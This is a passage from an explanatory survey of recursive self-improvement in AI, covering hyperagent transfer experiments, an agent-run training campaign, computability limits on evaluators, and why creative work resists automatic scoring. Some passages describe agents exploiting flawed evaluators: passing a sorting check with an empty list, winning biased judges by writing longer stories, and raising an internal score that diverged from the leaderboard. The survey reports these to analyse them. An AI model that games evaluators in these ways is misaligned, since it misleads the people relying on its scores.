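Each hyperagent then had 50 attempts to produce a maths grader. Their imp@50 was 0.630 (0.540–0.630). Agents from the customised DGM scored 0.0 (0.0–0.010) in a similar test, but they still used the DGM's fixed instruction step, which may explain much of the failure.

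A transferred hyperagent contains a meta agent and a task agent, and either could have caused the gain. To separate their effects, Zhang and colleagues took the chain of edits that had produced each hyperagent and removed those affecting one agent or the other.

| Part transferred | imp@50 in each of the five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
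| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

In *Hyperagents*, every run with a transferred meta agent did far better than every run with neither a transferred meta agent nor a transferred task agent. Transferring only the task agent helped in some runs and not in others. These results are the paper's best evidence that a system can get better at improving agents outside coding.

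Chen and colleagues examined papers available by 17 October 2026. They did not count the *Hyperagents* transfer experiment as a proper comparison of improvers because it moved both parts together. The version of 3 November includes the separated test, which meets their requirement of identical starting points but only partly meets their requirement of equal budgets. Both meta agents had 50 iterations, but an evolved meta agent can use more model calls in each one.

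The starting grader scored 0.0 because of its output format, so part of the gain measured by imp@50 comes from making its answers readable. imp@50 counts that part like any other gain, although the first points are usually much easier to win than the last. Maths grading also resembles paper review, since both require a model to read a technical text and choose from a few labels. Transfer to a less similar task would be more convincing.

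Zhang and colleagues credit the transferred meta agents' success to general methods the agents had developed, such as recording scores across generations and saving notes on what had worked. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from reading the agents' code, not from removing these methods and measuring the effect.

Few other studies have made this comparison. Of the 26 in Chen and colleagues' collection that claim a better improver, only four test the earlier and later improvers from the same starting point with equal budgets. In one of them, *MetaRSI / RSI2*, the updated improver raised a system's score by 7.2 points and the original raised it by 4.9. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a similar test of whether an agent produced by self-improvement could run the process better than the earlier, human-designed agent. Each agent ran three 50-step searches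 from the same starting agent, but the results were inconclusive, and more runs would have been too expensive.

### Limits on further improvement

If improvements to the meta agent compound, a transferred hyperagent should pull further ahead as it keeps modifying itself. Zhang and colleagues tested this on maths grading with 200 iterations and an editable meta agent. The transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 (0.550–0.720), while those that started from scratch reached 0.610 (0.510–0.680). The difference is not statistically significant.

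In the earlier test, transferred hyperagents reached 0.630 after 50 iterations with their meta agents held fixed. These separate runs ended only slightly higher, even with four times as many iterations and the freedom to rewrite the meta agent. The earlier learning therefore gave the hyperagents a faster start, but there is little sign that it raised the level they could reach. Zhang and colleagues report that progress levels off within a few hundred iterations, and suggest that the fixed tasks and evaluation may be responsible.

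DGM-H could still slightly improve a good design. It started from ProofAutoGrader, a handmade maths grader that scored 0.670 on the test tasks, and produced one that scored 0.700. On the full benchmark, which also includes the tasks used in the search, accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601. The new grader was better at recognising partly correct and almost correct solutions, but somewhat worse with fully correct ones.

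In a side experiment, the agents could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from a random choice. They repeatedly arrived at versions of a standard method that adds a bonus to the scores of agents with few children. The bonus was

w × √[ln(N + 1) / (n + 1)]

where n is the number of children an agent has, N is the total number of children and w is an adjustable weight. Averaged over paper review and robot reward design, the best agents scored 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with the self-written rules and 0.532 with the handmade rule. None of the differences is statistically significant. The self-written rules became more elaborate over time, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this made them less reliable.

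Later work suggests that hyperagents waste some effort on poor edits. In *Predict Before You Modify*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) added an editable component that predicts which tasks a proposed change will help or harm. The agent can revise the change before evaluating it, and the component then learns from the actual results. The researchers report that their system outperformed hyperagents in all four domains they tested, including when both systems had the same token budget.

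Zhang and colleagues describe unbounded or self-accelerating improvement as a long-term motivation for their work and do not claim to have shown it. They describe the method's potential scope as "any computable task", which refers to what a program could do in principle and is much broader than the four domains they tested.

### An agent that changes how a model is trained

DGM-H does not change the model's weights. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon that looks for better ways to train a model. It worked on the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA's Nemotron family. Post-training is the stage that adapts a pretrained model to particular uses. The target was a public NVIDIA competition in which models solve logic puzzles by finding a hidden rule.

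Each round begins with eight identical coding agents and the same human-checked training code. One agent reruns the standard training to show how much results vary by chance. The other seven each test a different kind of change, for example to the mix of training data. A collector agent summarises the results, and a meta agent uses the summary to rewrite the search policy, which contains instructions on what the next round's agents should try and avoid. The meta agent cannot edit its own standing rules, which people wrote.

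An earlier design gave the agents specialised roles, with one preparing data and another training the model. Shi and colleagues think it failed partly because accidental differences built up as agents continued from each other's unfinished work. In the final design, every round starts again from the original training code, and only the search policy and a log of findings carry over.

| Round | Internal development score | Public leaderboard score |
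|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The final model ranked eighth of about 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026, when the top score was 0.87. By round 3, the agents had found ways to raise the internal score on equation puzzles from about 0.65 to up to 0.82, but the leaderboard score barely moved. When they gave those puzzles less weight, the internal score for that category fell but the leaderboard score did not. The meta agent then changed the policy to look for edits that might raise the leaderboard score even if they lowered the internal one.

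Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery, because the system changed what it counted as evidence. That is partly true, since the meta agent found for itself the point at which the internal score stopped being useful. But people had already told it to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch the gap between the two scores. The new policy was followed by a rise of just one point, in a single campaign that nobody has repeated.

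They also describe the leaderboard score as held-out, but it does not meet the usual standard for a held-out test, because the collector read the leaderboard in every round and the results shaped the next search policy.

The campaign improved a model but did not make it better at improving models. The design does not have the newly trained model run the next experiments, and skill at logic puzzles would not necessarily help it do so. *RSI-Env* describes a short sequence that comes closer to a recursive loop. An agent first changed its own code, which raised its score on a factual question-answering benchmark from 82.0% to 85.0%. The updated agent then wrote 48 training examples and trained its model on them, which raised the score to 88.0%. In other parts of the experiments, gains on the target benchmark sometimes came with losses on others.

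Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, doubts that such experiments lead to AI systems that build ever better successors. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, he argues that a system cannot recursively improve itself unless it can also improve its training and hardware and test the results exhaustively in the real world. A-Evolve-Training addresses only training, and only for one model and one competition. Bentley's standard is stricter than the definitions most researchers use, but it includes several things that people still supply.

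*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a September 2026 survey by Wu, Xu and colleagues, is more favourable but still cautious. It concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but that no study has yet established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. The separated test in *Hyperagents* fits this description well. The survey names feedback quality as one of the main constraints, along with independent validation and how updates interact.

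## Computable tasks and checkable tasks

Zhang and colleagues describe hyperagents as able, in principle, to improve at "any computable task". Their reason is that Python is Turing-complete, meaning it can express any calculation that any other programming language can, given enough time and memory. A hyperagent can edit all of its own code, so it could in principle turn itself into any program. That is true, but an agent needs more than a language that can express a solution.

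A task is computable if some program gives a correct output for every input. The definition sets no limit on how long the program takes, and nobody has to know what the program is. For example, a short program can find the shortest round trip through 30 cities by listing every route and adding up the distances, so the task is computable. But there are about 4.4 × 10³⁰ routes, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 140 trillion years.

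### Four conditions for success

For a self-improvement loop to master a task, four things have to be true:

- Some program solves the task.
- The agent's language can express that program.
- The search finds the program, or one nearly as good, within its budget.
- The evaluator can recognise the program, or at least rank it above worse ones.

Turing-completeness guarantees only that Python can express the program if one exists.

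Some tasks cannot be solved by any program. In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Lu proves that self-modification does not remove this limit, even for an agent that rewrites its own evaluator and method of improvement. A fixed program could simulate the agent step by step, including every rewrite, so it could answer any question that the agent can answer. The agent could answer more only by consulting an outside source whose answers no program could calculate.

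Turing-completeness does not help with the search either. There are about 6 × 10¹⁹⁷ possible texts of just 100 keyboard characters, while a DGM-Hyperagents search on paper review and robot rewards ran for 100 iterations. Such a search can succeed because a language model's proposals are far better than random text, but Python does not ensure that the model will propose the right program. The worst and best agents in these experiments used the same programming language, so Turing-completeness cannot explain why some did better.

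Given unlimited time, a program that tried every possible text in order of length would eventually reach a solution, but it would need a way to recognise it. Even a limited search can have this problem, as when the evaluator could not read the first paper-review agent's answers.

A task can be computable even if nobody knows which program solves it. Take the question of whether the world's population will exceed 10 billion in 2060. One program prints "yes" and another prints "no". One of them is correct, so the task is computable, but nobody knows which program to choose. Lu uses the same kind of example to show that choosing the right program can require the information the task asks for.

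In DGM-Hyperagents, people supply the evaluator before the search begins. It would therefore be more accurate to claim that hyperagents might improve at any computable task if someone provides a suitable evaluator for it and the search finds useful changes.

### What an evaluator can learn from code

No general procedure can determine from a rewrite's code how the new version will behave, so evaluators need to run benchmarks. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof of this limit in 1953. Rice's theorem covers any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. For each such property, no program can examine arbitrary code and always correctly determine whether the code has it.

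Suppose, for example, that a checker could always tell whether a routine sorts every list correctly. For any program P, we can write a routine that runs P, ignores its output and then sorts the list by a reliable method. This routine sorts correctly if P stops, but never returns a list if P runs forever. The checker could therefore be used to determine whether P stops, which would solve the halting problem, and that is impossible.

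The theorem is narrower than it may sound. It does not prevent people from proving that a particular sorting routine is correct, and a cautious checker can reject every program that it is unable to analyse. Nor does it apply to features of the text, such as the length of a file. It also leaves room for questions with a time limit. To find out whether an agent solves 60 given tasks in an hour each, an evaluator can run the agent and see. This is why benchmarks remain possible, but the result covers only those 60 tasks. (The incompleteness that limits a Gödel machine is a related but separate obstacle, which concerns what the machine can prove.)

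An evaluator might instead read the old and new code and pick test inputs that would expose any difference between them. Lu shows that no general procedure can do this reliably either, even for two programs that always stop. Let Q be any program, and compare these two:

- F(t) always returns 0.
- G(t) returns 1 if Q stops within t steps, and 0 otherwise.

If Q stops after exactly five million steps, F and G agree for every t below five million and differ from then on. If Q never stops, they always agree. A procedure that could always choose enough test inputs to tell whether F and G always agree would solve the halting problem, because one could run G on those inputs and see whether it ever returned 1.

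If two programs are guaranteed to differ on some input, an evaluator can find the difference by trying inputs one by one. Checking is harder when the programs may behave identically, as when an agent rewrites a tool to make it faster without changing its output. In general, no number of matching results proves that the two versions always behave the same way.

### When a few answers settle every case

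A handful of tests can sometimes establish that a program is correct on every input. Lu works out exactly when this happens for a simple family of rules. A learner asks a teacher for the correct answers to chosen inputs and must decide when it knows enough to continue alone.

In the smallest example, each input is a whole number, and only the last three digits of its binary form matter. Call them x₁, x₂ and x₃, for the ones, twos and fours. The hidden rule is

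f(n) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃ (mod 2)

where each θ is 0 or 1, and "mod 2" means that the answer is 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. The learner knows this formula but not the three values of θ, so there are eight possible rules.

Suppose the true rule is x₁ + x₂, and the learner asks about 3, 5 and 6. The teacher replies 0, 1 and 1. Six of the eight rules are now impossible, but two remain:

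| Input | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | True rule, x₁ + x₂ | Rival rule, x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rules give the same answers on all three tests but different answers on input 1. A learner that adopted the rival rule would pass every test and still be wrong on half of all numbers.

The learner gained no information by asking about 6. Adding the binary digits of 3 and 5 column by column, mod 2, gives the digits of 6, so the answer for 6 had to be 0 + 1 = 1 whichever rule was true. Input 1 can't be made from 3 and 5 in this way, so asking about it does provide new information. After the answers for 3, 5 and 1, only the true rule is left, and the learner can answer correctly for every whole number without asking again.

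In general, the answers certify a solver on all inputs exactly when combining the digit patterns of the tested inputs can produce every pattern an input can have. If r independent patterns are needed, r well-chosen questions are enough. No method can guarantee success with fewer, because there are 2ʳ possible rules and each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number left. For example, with 16 digits, 16 well-chosen questions identify one rule among 65,536.

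Lu also ran simulations with 8, 12 and 16 digits. A learner that made one suitable query per digit identified the rule every time. Another learner stopped once its predictions stopped changing. When nine-tenths of the inputs came from a restricted range, it stopped with an error rate above 2% in 193 of 600 trials, because it had received too few unusual inputs to change its predictions.

### The assumption behind the guarantee

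The learner can be certain because it knows that only the last three digits matter. If the rule could also depend on the fourth digit, the same answers for 1, 3 and 5 would leave two rules that disagree on input 8. Testing every number below 8 would not distinguish them. Without any restriction on the possible rules, a finite set of answers never settles the remaining cases. Lu proves that any such set is consistent both with a rule that a program can compute and with one that no program can compute. No general procedure can extract the necessary restriction from arbitrary code.

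Nobody has a comparable description of the tasks a coding agent may face, so success on 60 of them, however carefully chosen, does not guarantee success on the next. A statistical test relies on a weaker assumption, that future tasks resemble the tested ones, but it gives only a probability.

Lu states that these results do not limit practical improvement. For example, an agent could become faster by storing the answers to more and more inputs, without ever solving a task that was previously uncomputable. Better prompts, tools and search methods can likewise bring large gains. The simulations used simple symbolic programs and a teacher that never made mistakes, so they are not estimates of how fast a language-model agent could improve. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has confirmed parts of the theory, but the full check is unfinished.

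### The asymmetry of verification

In practice, whether checking is much easier than solving matters more than whether a checker can be perfect. The AI researcher Jason Wei calls this difference the asymmetry of verification in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). A Sudoku puzzle can take a long time to solve, but anyone can quickly check a completed grid. Adding two 900-digit numbers is about as much work as checking the sum. For other tasks, checking a solution is harder than proposing one. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

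People can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance. Checking a program by reading it is slow, but a good set of tests, once written, can check any number of programs. An answer key does the same for a maths competition. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench and Polyglot depend on this kind of preparation.

Wei's "verifier's law" is the claim that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions that make a task suitable:

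- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes no more than a few seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
- The result of the check corresponds closely to the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions, and does not merely accept or reject them.

A benchmark can meet the last condition even if each answer is marked only right or wrong, because the share of tasks solved provides a scale. One of Wei's examples, finding the smallest hexagon that can contain 11 hexagons with sides of length 1, meets all five conditions. AlphaEvolve has worked on problems of this kind. This search needs no held-out test because its only aim is a better arrangement of those 11 hexagons. A self-improving agent has a harder job because its edits should also help with tasks outside the search.

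The word "law" is too strong, because the benchmark record cannot establish that progress is proportional to verifiability. Wei points out that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. He also notes that a benchmark without an easy check would struggle to become popular, so the record contains few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. The law is more convincing as an explanation of how training works, since a system can learn more from many accurate scores than from a few unreliable ones.

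Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, likewise considers verifiability the best predictor of what a neural network can learn to do well. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted, Karpathy says the environment must be able to start a new attempt, allow many attempts and reward them. He and Wei write mainly about training a model's weights, which usually takes far more attempts than searching over agent code, so speed matters less for agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its search worked even though each SWE-bench attempt took much longer than a few seconds.

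Current research follows the same pattern. In self-play, a model improves by generating its own practice material. In their survey *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) found that studies of self-play for language models are concentrated in areas with verifiable answers. They attribute this imbalance to the verifier's law. The imbalance alone does not show that self-play fails elsewhere.

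The asymmetry of verification also resembles an open question in computer science, whether P equals NP, which is roughly whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. In another version of his essay, published alongside *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei explains that his claim sets no limit on how long AI would take to find a solution. The claim also extends to physical tasks, such as finding a better catalyst, if people can build equipment that measures many results quickly.

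### Eight tasks compared

Wei's conditions can be applied to tasks far from programming. He did not rate the eight tasks below, and some of the entries are rough judgements.

| Task | Do people agree on what is good? | Time per check | Many checks at once? | Does the score match what people want? | Can it rank solutions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting a list | Yes | Under a second | Yes | Almost perfectly | Yes, by speed |
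| Bug fix with tests | Mostly | Seconds to minutes | Yes | Well, if the tests are thorough | Yes, by tests passed |
| Formal proof | Yes | Seconds to minutes | Yes | Almost perfectly, for the theorem as written | No, valid or invalid |
| Robot gait | Yes, for a set target speed | Minutes or more in a simulator | Yes | Well in simulation, less surely on a real robot | Yes |
| Drug candidate | Mostly | Years in patients | Only a few | Well in large trials, less well in laboratory tests | Partly |
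| Long-range forecast | Yes, once the date arrives | Years or decades | Yes, after the same long wait | Poorly for a single event | Yes, over many events |
| Conference review | Often not | Under a second with a stored decision | Yes | Only as agreement with past decisions | Yes, by share of matches |
| Poem | Often not | Minutes for a reader | Only with many readers | It depends on the reader | Yes, but readers may differ |

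All eight tasks are computable in the weak sense that, once someone has defined what counts as a correct answer, some program could print one. A program can print the formula of an effective drug as easily as a sorted list. The tasks differ in how well an evaluator can tell a good output from a bad one.

Even sorting needs a carefully written check. If the evaluator confirms only that each item is at least as large as the one before, a program can pass by returning an empty list. The evaluator must also confirm that the output contains the same items as the input. Together, these conditions cover everything people normally mean by sorting.

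For a bug fix, the tests serve as a description of what the software should do. In a blog post on verification, Alperen Keles argues that the facts a machine checks depend on who chose them, and he doubts that two people would write exactly the same tests for one system. Whether the code passes is objective, but the choice of tests is partly a matter of judgement. A formal proof is safer because the checker examines every step, but someone still has to check that the formal theorem states the intended claim.

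In the robot experiment, Zhang and colleagues measured the difference between the robot's walking speed and the target speed, then averaged six runs to reduce the effect of chance. The simulator can repeat this measurement as often as needed. A drug's effect is just as real, but measuring it in patients is slow and expensive. A search for new drugs would have to rely on quicker laboratory measurements, and molecules that score well on these may later fail in the body.

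Forecasts are slow to check, and a single result can also mislead. A standard score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a true chance of 60%. If it happens, a forecaster who said 60% scores 0.16, while one who said 90% scores 0.01. The overconfident forecaster will therefore get the better score 60% of the time. Scoring both forecasters on many similar events would reveal the mistake, but there may not be any similar events for a forecast about 2060.

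An agent's work on conference review is easy to check only when its goal is to match decisions that reviewers have already made. If it had to write a helpful review, those decisions would not show whether it had succeeded.

### What the poem lacks

Any language model can write poems, and the poems themselves are computable. There are finitely many texts of up to 1,000 characters, and for each one there is a program that prints it. If one of those texts is the best poem of that length, then some program writes it.

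The difficulty is in the word "best". AlphaEvolve looks for the program p with the highest value V(p), and for the hexagon problem V rises as the outer hexagon gets smaller. For a poem, someone first has to decide what V is. It could be:

- whether the text has 14 lines, ten syllables per line and a given rhyme scheme
- the average rating from ten named readers
- the score from a language model acting as a judge

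Each of these would make the task definite, but each could select a different poem. A program can check the rhyme scheme instantly, but a bad poem can satisfy it. The ten readers would give a more meaningful score, but they would have to read every new poem, and another ten might disagree with them. The model judge is practical to run thousands of times, but checking whether its score reflects what readers value requires readers.

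Preparing checks in advance helps less for poems than for code. A test suite can check a new program because it tests what the program does. A stored rating applies only to the poem that people rated, so when the agent writes a new one, someone has to judge it or predict how people would.

A clearer request could supply some of the missing information. Suppose two people each ask for "a poem about the sea for my father", and one wants a comic verse while the other wants an elegy. An agent that receives only those words cannot be sure of satisfying both. More generally, Lu proves that if two situations look identical to a program but require different answers, no amount of computation can guarantee the right answer in both. This does not show that an agent always needs human help, because one extra sentence in each request would remove the ambiguity. But knowing that the father would like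 a comic poem does not give the agent a rule for telling a good one from a bad one.

### The argument against creative work

These differences lead to an argument about where self-improving agents can be expected to work:

1. The loop keeps changes that its evaluator favours.
2. It needs many evaluations, so each one has to be cheap.
3. Creative work has no cheap evaluator that stays accurate when a search optimises for its score.
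4. The loop is therefore an unreliable way to improve creative work.

The first premise describes how most of these systems select changes. ELITE is a partial exception because it chose edits without using task scores, but it still relied on a model's judgement of the code and on checks that the program worked.

A rough calculation supports the second. A search that produced 100 versions of a poetry agent and tested each on 100 requests would generate 10,000 poems. At five minutes per poem, one reader would need about 833 hours, or nearly 21 working weeks, to judge them all. Running the search five times, as Zhang and colleagues did for each method, would take the reader about two years. Testing only the promising versions in full would reduce the work, but a single reader's taste would still be a narrow standard.

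The argument depends most on the third premise. An evaluator that is accurate on ordinary poems can be unreliable on the ones that a search selects. Suppose 10 of 1,000 poems are excellent, and an automatic judge gives top marks to 9 of them and, by mistake, to 20 of the others. It has classified almost 98% of the poems correctly, yet 20 of the 29 with top marks are not excellent. If the agent then learns what those 20 have in common, it can produce more like them, and the judge's accuracy will fall further. Language models can make this kind of mistake. When Yu and colleagues tested whether length, formatting or tone would mislead model judges, GPT-5.1 preferred the right answer only 54% of the time without written criteria and 75% with them.

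The conclusion is about reliability and does not rule out every improvement. A loop could still stop a poetry agent from breaking off mid-line, because a program can detect many such faults. The third premise could also be refuted. If an evaluator that needed little compute kept matching readers' judgments throughout a long search, including on the poems it scored highest, the main reason for treating creative work differently from code would disappear.

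## Why creative work is hard to check automatically

An automatic evaluator for creative work would have to predict what readers will think of a text. Readers often disagree with each other, and existing automatic scores correlate only weakly with their opinions.

### Disagreement between readers

Researchers at Alibaba trained a language model to judge stories because human judges are slow and expensive. Their paper, *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), also cites two studies from 2025 as evidence that human raters of creative writing often disagree.

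Raw percentages make agreement look better than it is, because two raters will agree on some cases by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If two raters agree on a share P of the cases and would agree on a share C by chance, then

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If two editors each accept half of 100 stories and give the same verdict on 65, kappa is only 0.30, because chance alone would produce 50 matching verdicts.

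Machine-learning conferences have measured disagreement among experts directly. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These two figures imply that each committee accepted roughly a quarter of the papers. Committees that accepted a quarter at random would agree on 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5% of them, which gives

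κ = (0.75 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.33

Reviewers of research can at least appeal to shared standards of evidence, so it would be surprising if readers of poems agreed much more.

The usual remedy is to average several ratings. In *CLIN* (2026), a study of creativity in short Persian literary texts, five annotators rated each of 200 texts from 1 to 3, and their average served as the standard for testing model judges. If the scores of any two raters have a correlation of r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

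kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

This is the expected correlation with the average of another k raters of the same kind. With r = 0.3, five raters reach a reliability of 0.68, and it takes 21 to reach 0.90.

The formula treats disagreement as error around a single true score, which is only partly right for creative work. If half the readers love rhyme and the other half dislike it, a bigger panel produces a steadier average that matches nobody's taste. An agent that optimises this average may learn to write inoffensive poems instead of ones that some readers would love.

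Training the raters can also increase agreement. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses 263 pairs of texts scored by 11 professional evaluators, who first spent eight hours learning to apply the same criteria for creativity, style and emotional resonance. But ordinary readers don't have this training. The benchmark also leaves out pairs with tied scores, so it doesn't test LLM judges on the pairs the professionals found hardest to rank.

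### What word overlap misses

Older automatic measures, such as BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR, count the words and short phrases that a text shares with a reference text. This works acceptably for translation, since good translations of the same sentence tend to resemble each other. Li and colleagues point out that this overlap doesn't measure a story's coherence or originality.

Scoring a sentence by how many words it shares with a reference can rank nonsense above a close paraphrase. If the reference is "The dog slept by the door", the sentence "The door slept by the dog" contains all six of its words and four of its five pairs of neighbouring words. "A hound dozed on the threshold" means nearly the same as the reference but shares only the word "the" with it.

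Scoring a story by its similarity to a reference story does not work, even if the program can recognise synonyms. A copy of the reference gets a perfect score, while an excellent story about something else gets a very low one. More references would not solve this, because nobody can list every good story in advance.

### How often model judges agree with people

A language model can recognise that a hound is a dog, and it can compare two stories without a reference text. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models do this on 2,480 pairs of Reddit stories, each labelled with the story people preferred. The best general-purpose judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with people on 73% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Models trained on another 43,827 labelled pairs reached 78%. In an online study, human readers also generally agreed with the trained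 models' preferences on new stories written by language models.

Agreement was lower in a test with professionals. Li and colleagues trained their judge partly on more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations labelled by screenwriters. On 500 test pairs, it chose the screenwriters' favourite 68% of the time, compared with 78% in the test with Reddit users. The standard error is about two points, so chance does not explain the gap. But the tests used different stories and models, so the gap doesn't prove that professionals are harder to predict than Reddit users.

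The order of the stories can also affect a model's verdict. To prepare their training data, Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge each pair once in each order. They kept only the pairs for which it gave the screenwriters' answer both times, which left about 1,400, or roughly a third. Random verdicts would have left a quarter. They dropped the other pairs either because the verdict changed with the order or because the model disagreed with the screenwriters both times.

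*EnGRICH* (2026), a later project that uses people's critiques to train judges, presents every LitBench pair in both orders and averages the results, so a judge that always picks the first story scores exactly 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and stronger models may do better. However, length and tone still misled the newer GPT-5.1 in the tests by Yu and colleagues.

Whether 78% is good depends on how often readers agree with each other. A judge at 78% is almost as good as a typical reader who sides with the majority on 80% of the pairs, but much worse than one who does so on 95%.

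The kind of error matters more to a search than the number of errors. Suppose readers prefer a new version of an agent to the old one on 60% of requests. If a judge is right 73% of the time and its errors have nothing to do with which version wrote the story, it will prefer the new version on

0.60 × 0.73 + 0.40 × 0.27 = 54.6%

of requests. The lead over 50% shrinks from 10 points to 4.6. It then takes about 470 comparisons, compared with 100 by perfectly accurate readers, before the lead exceeds two standard errors. A model can make 470 comparisons quickly, so errors of this kind are only an inconvenience.

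But a judge with the same overall accuracy might be consistently biased toward longer stories. A new version of the agent could then win most comparisons just by writing longer stories, even if readers like them less. Running more comparisons would make the wrong result look more certain.

Model judgements contain useful information. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had small models write several stories for the same prompt, compare them in pairs and keep the winner. The winners beat single, unselected stories more than half the time, and the advantage grew with the number of stories to choose from. This supports the researchers' view that recognising a good story is easier than writing one. However, GPT-5.2 made the final comparisons, so the result shows that one model's choices tend to agree with another model's judgements, which may differ from those of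 readers.

### Originality as a moving standard

People usually expect creative work to be new as well as good, and whether something is new depends on what already exists. One reviewer in the study by Kirgis and colleagues criticised a paper written by an AI agent for largely repeating earlier research, but the same text could have been original before that research was published.

A program could try to measure originality as the distance between a new work x and the most similar work in a collection H:

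N(x, H) = min d(x, h), over all h in H

Here d is 0 for identical works and 1 for works with nothing in common. Suppose H contains existing poems about the sea, and an agent writes one narrated by a lighthouse. Nothing in H closely resembles it, so it scores 0.8. If H stays fixed, the agent can write a thousand more lighthouse poems, which readers would tire of, and each will still score about 0.8 because H doesn't include the first.

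Adding each new poem to H prevents this, and the second lighthouse poem might score 0.2. But a poem's N can only fall or stay the same as H grows, so an agent of constant ability would tend to get lower scores over time. A poem that scores 0.5 late in the search may be more original than one that scored 0.6 at the beginning. Researchers could rescore all the poems against the final collection, but then the first lighthouse poem would score lower because later poems imitated it.

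The thousandth program to sort a list is as correct as the first, whereas a creative work is less original if it resembles earlier ones. Scoring a work by its distance from earlier ones gives high marks to a string of random letters, so the score needs to be combined with a measure of quality, which brings back the problems with model judges.

### The cost of human scoring

If automatic scores can't be trusted, people could read everything the agent writes. Consider a search as long as the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run, with 80 versions that each write 60 pieces. Three readers score every piece and take ten minutes over each:

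80 × 60 × 3 × 10 minutes = 144,000 minutes = 2,400 hours

That reading would take one person 60 working weeks, or three people 20 weeks. At $30 an hour, it would cost $72,000, more than three times the $22,000 spent on the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run. A larger team could finish sooner by dividing up the pieces, but a version might then score well because it happened to get generous readers.

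This is an upper bound, because people could score the versions in stages, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does with its coding tests. For example, a program could first reject half the versions for obvious faults, such as unfinished texts. One reader could then score ten pieces from each remaining version, and only the best ten versions would go on to three readers.

| Stage | Versions | Pieces per version | Readers per piece | Hours |
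|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | 80 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Short test | 40 | 10 | 1 | 67 |
| Full test | 10 | 50 | 3 | 250 |
| Total | | | | 317 |

The total falls by 87%, to about eight working weeks for one person. But the selection is less reliable, since a good version could fail the short test if one reader disliked its ten pieces.

Pairwise comparison asks a reader which of two stories is better, so it doesn't depend on their idea of what deserves 7 out of 10, which may drift over eight weeks. Motwani and colleagues argue that comparisons are also easier for model judges and can provide a signal even when absolute quality is unclear. Comparisons don't save much reading, however, because each one involves two texts.

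One benchmark that Motwani and colleagues use compares two models on 40 pairs of stories. At ten minutes a story, one person would need more than 13 hours to judge them. With 40 pairs, the standard error of the preference rate is about 8 percentage points, so the test could identify a version that readers prefer 75% of the time, but not one they prefer 55% of the time. Detecting the smaller advantage would take about 400 pairs, so deciding whether to keep a single edit would require about 133 hours of reading.

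The savings make a single search affordable for a well-funded project, but human scoring is still less practical than running tests on code, since five runs of even the staged search would take almost 1,600 hours.

### Open-ended research

Research is harder to check automatically than coding but easier than poetry. A program can check whether an experiment runs or measure how fast code is, but it can't judge whether the research question was worth asking.

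Progress has been fast on tasks with a numerical goal. One such task involves training code, and each attempt at it ends with a measured speed. In its June 2026 post *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic reported that the speed-up its models achieved on this task rose from about 3× to about 52× in a year.

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on the less measurable part of research. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central research questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, with six days and $3,000 in model credits for each. The agents did all the engineering, including searching the literature, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. But the submissions' original authors, who graded the agents' papers, rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Another run, using GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions, had similar problems.

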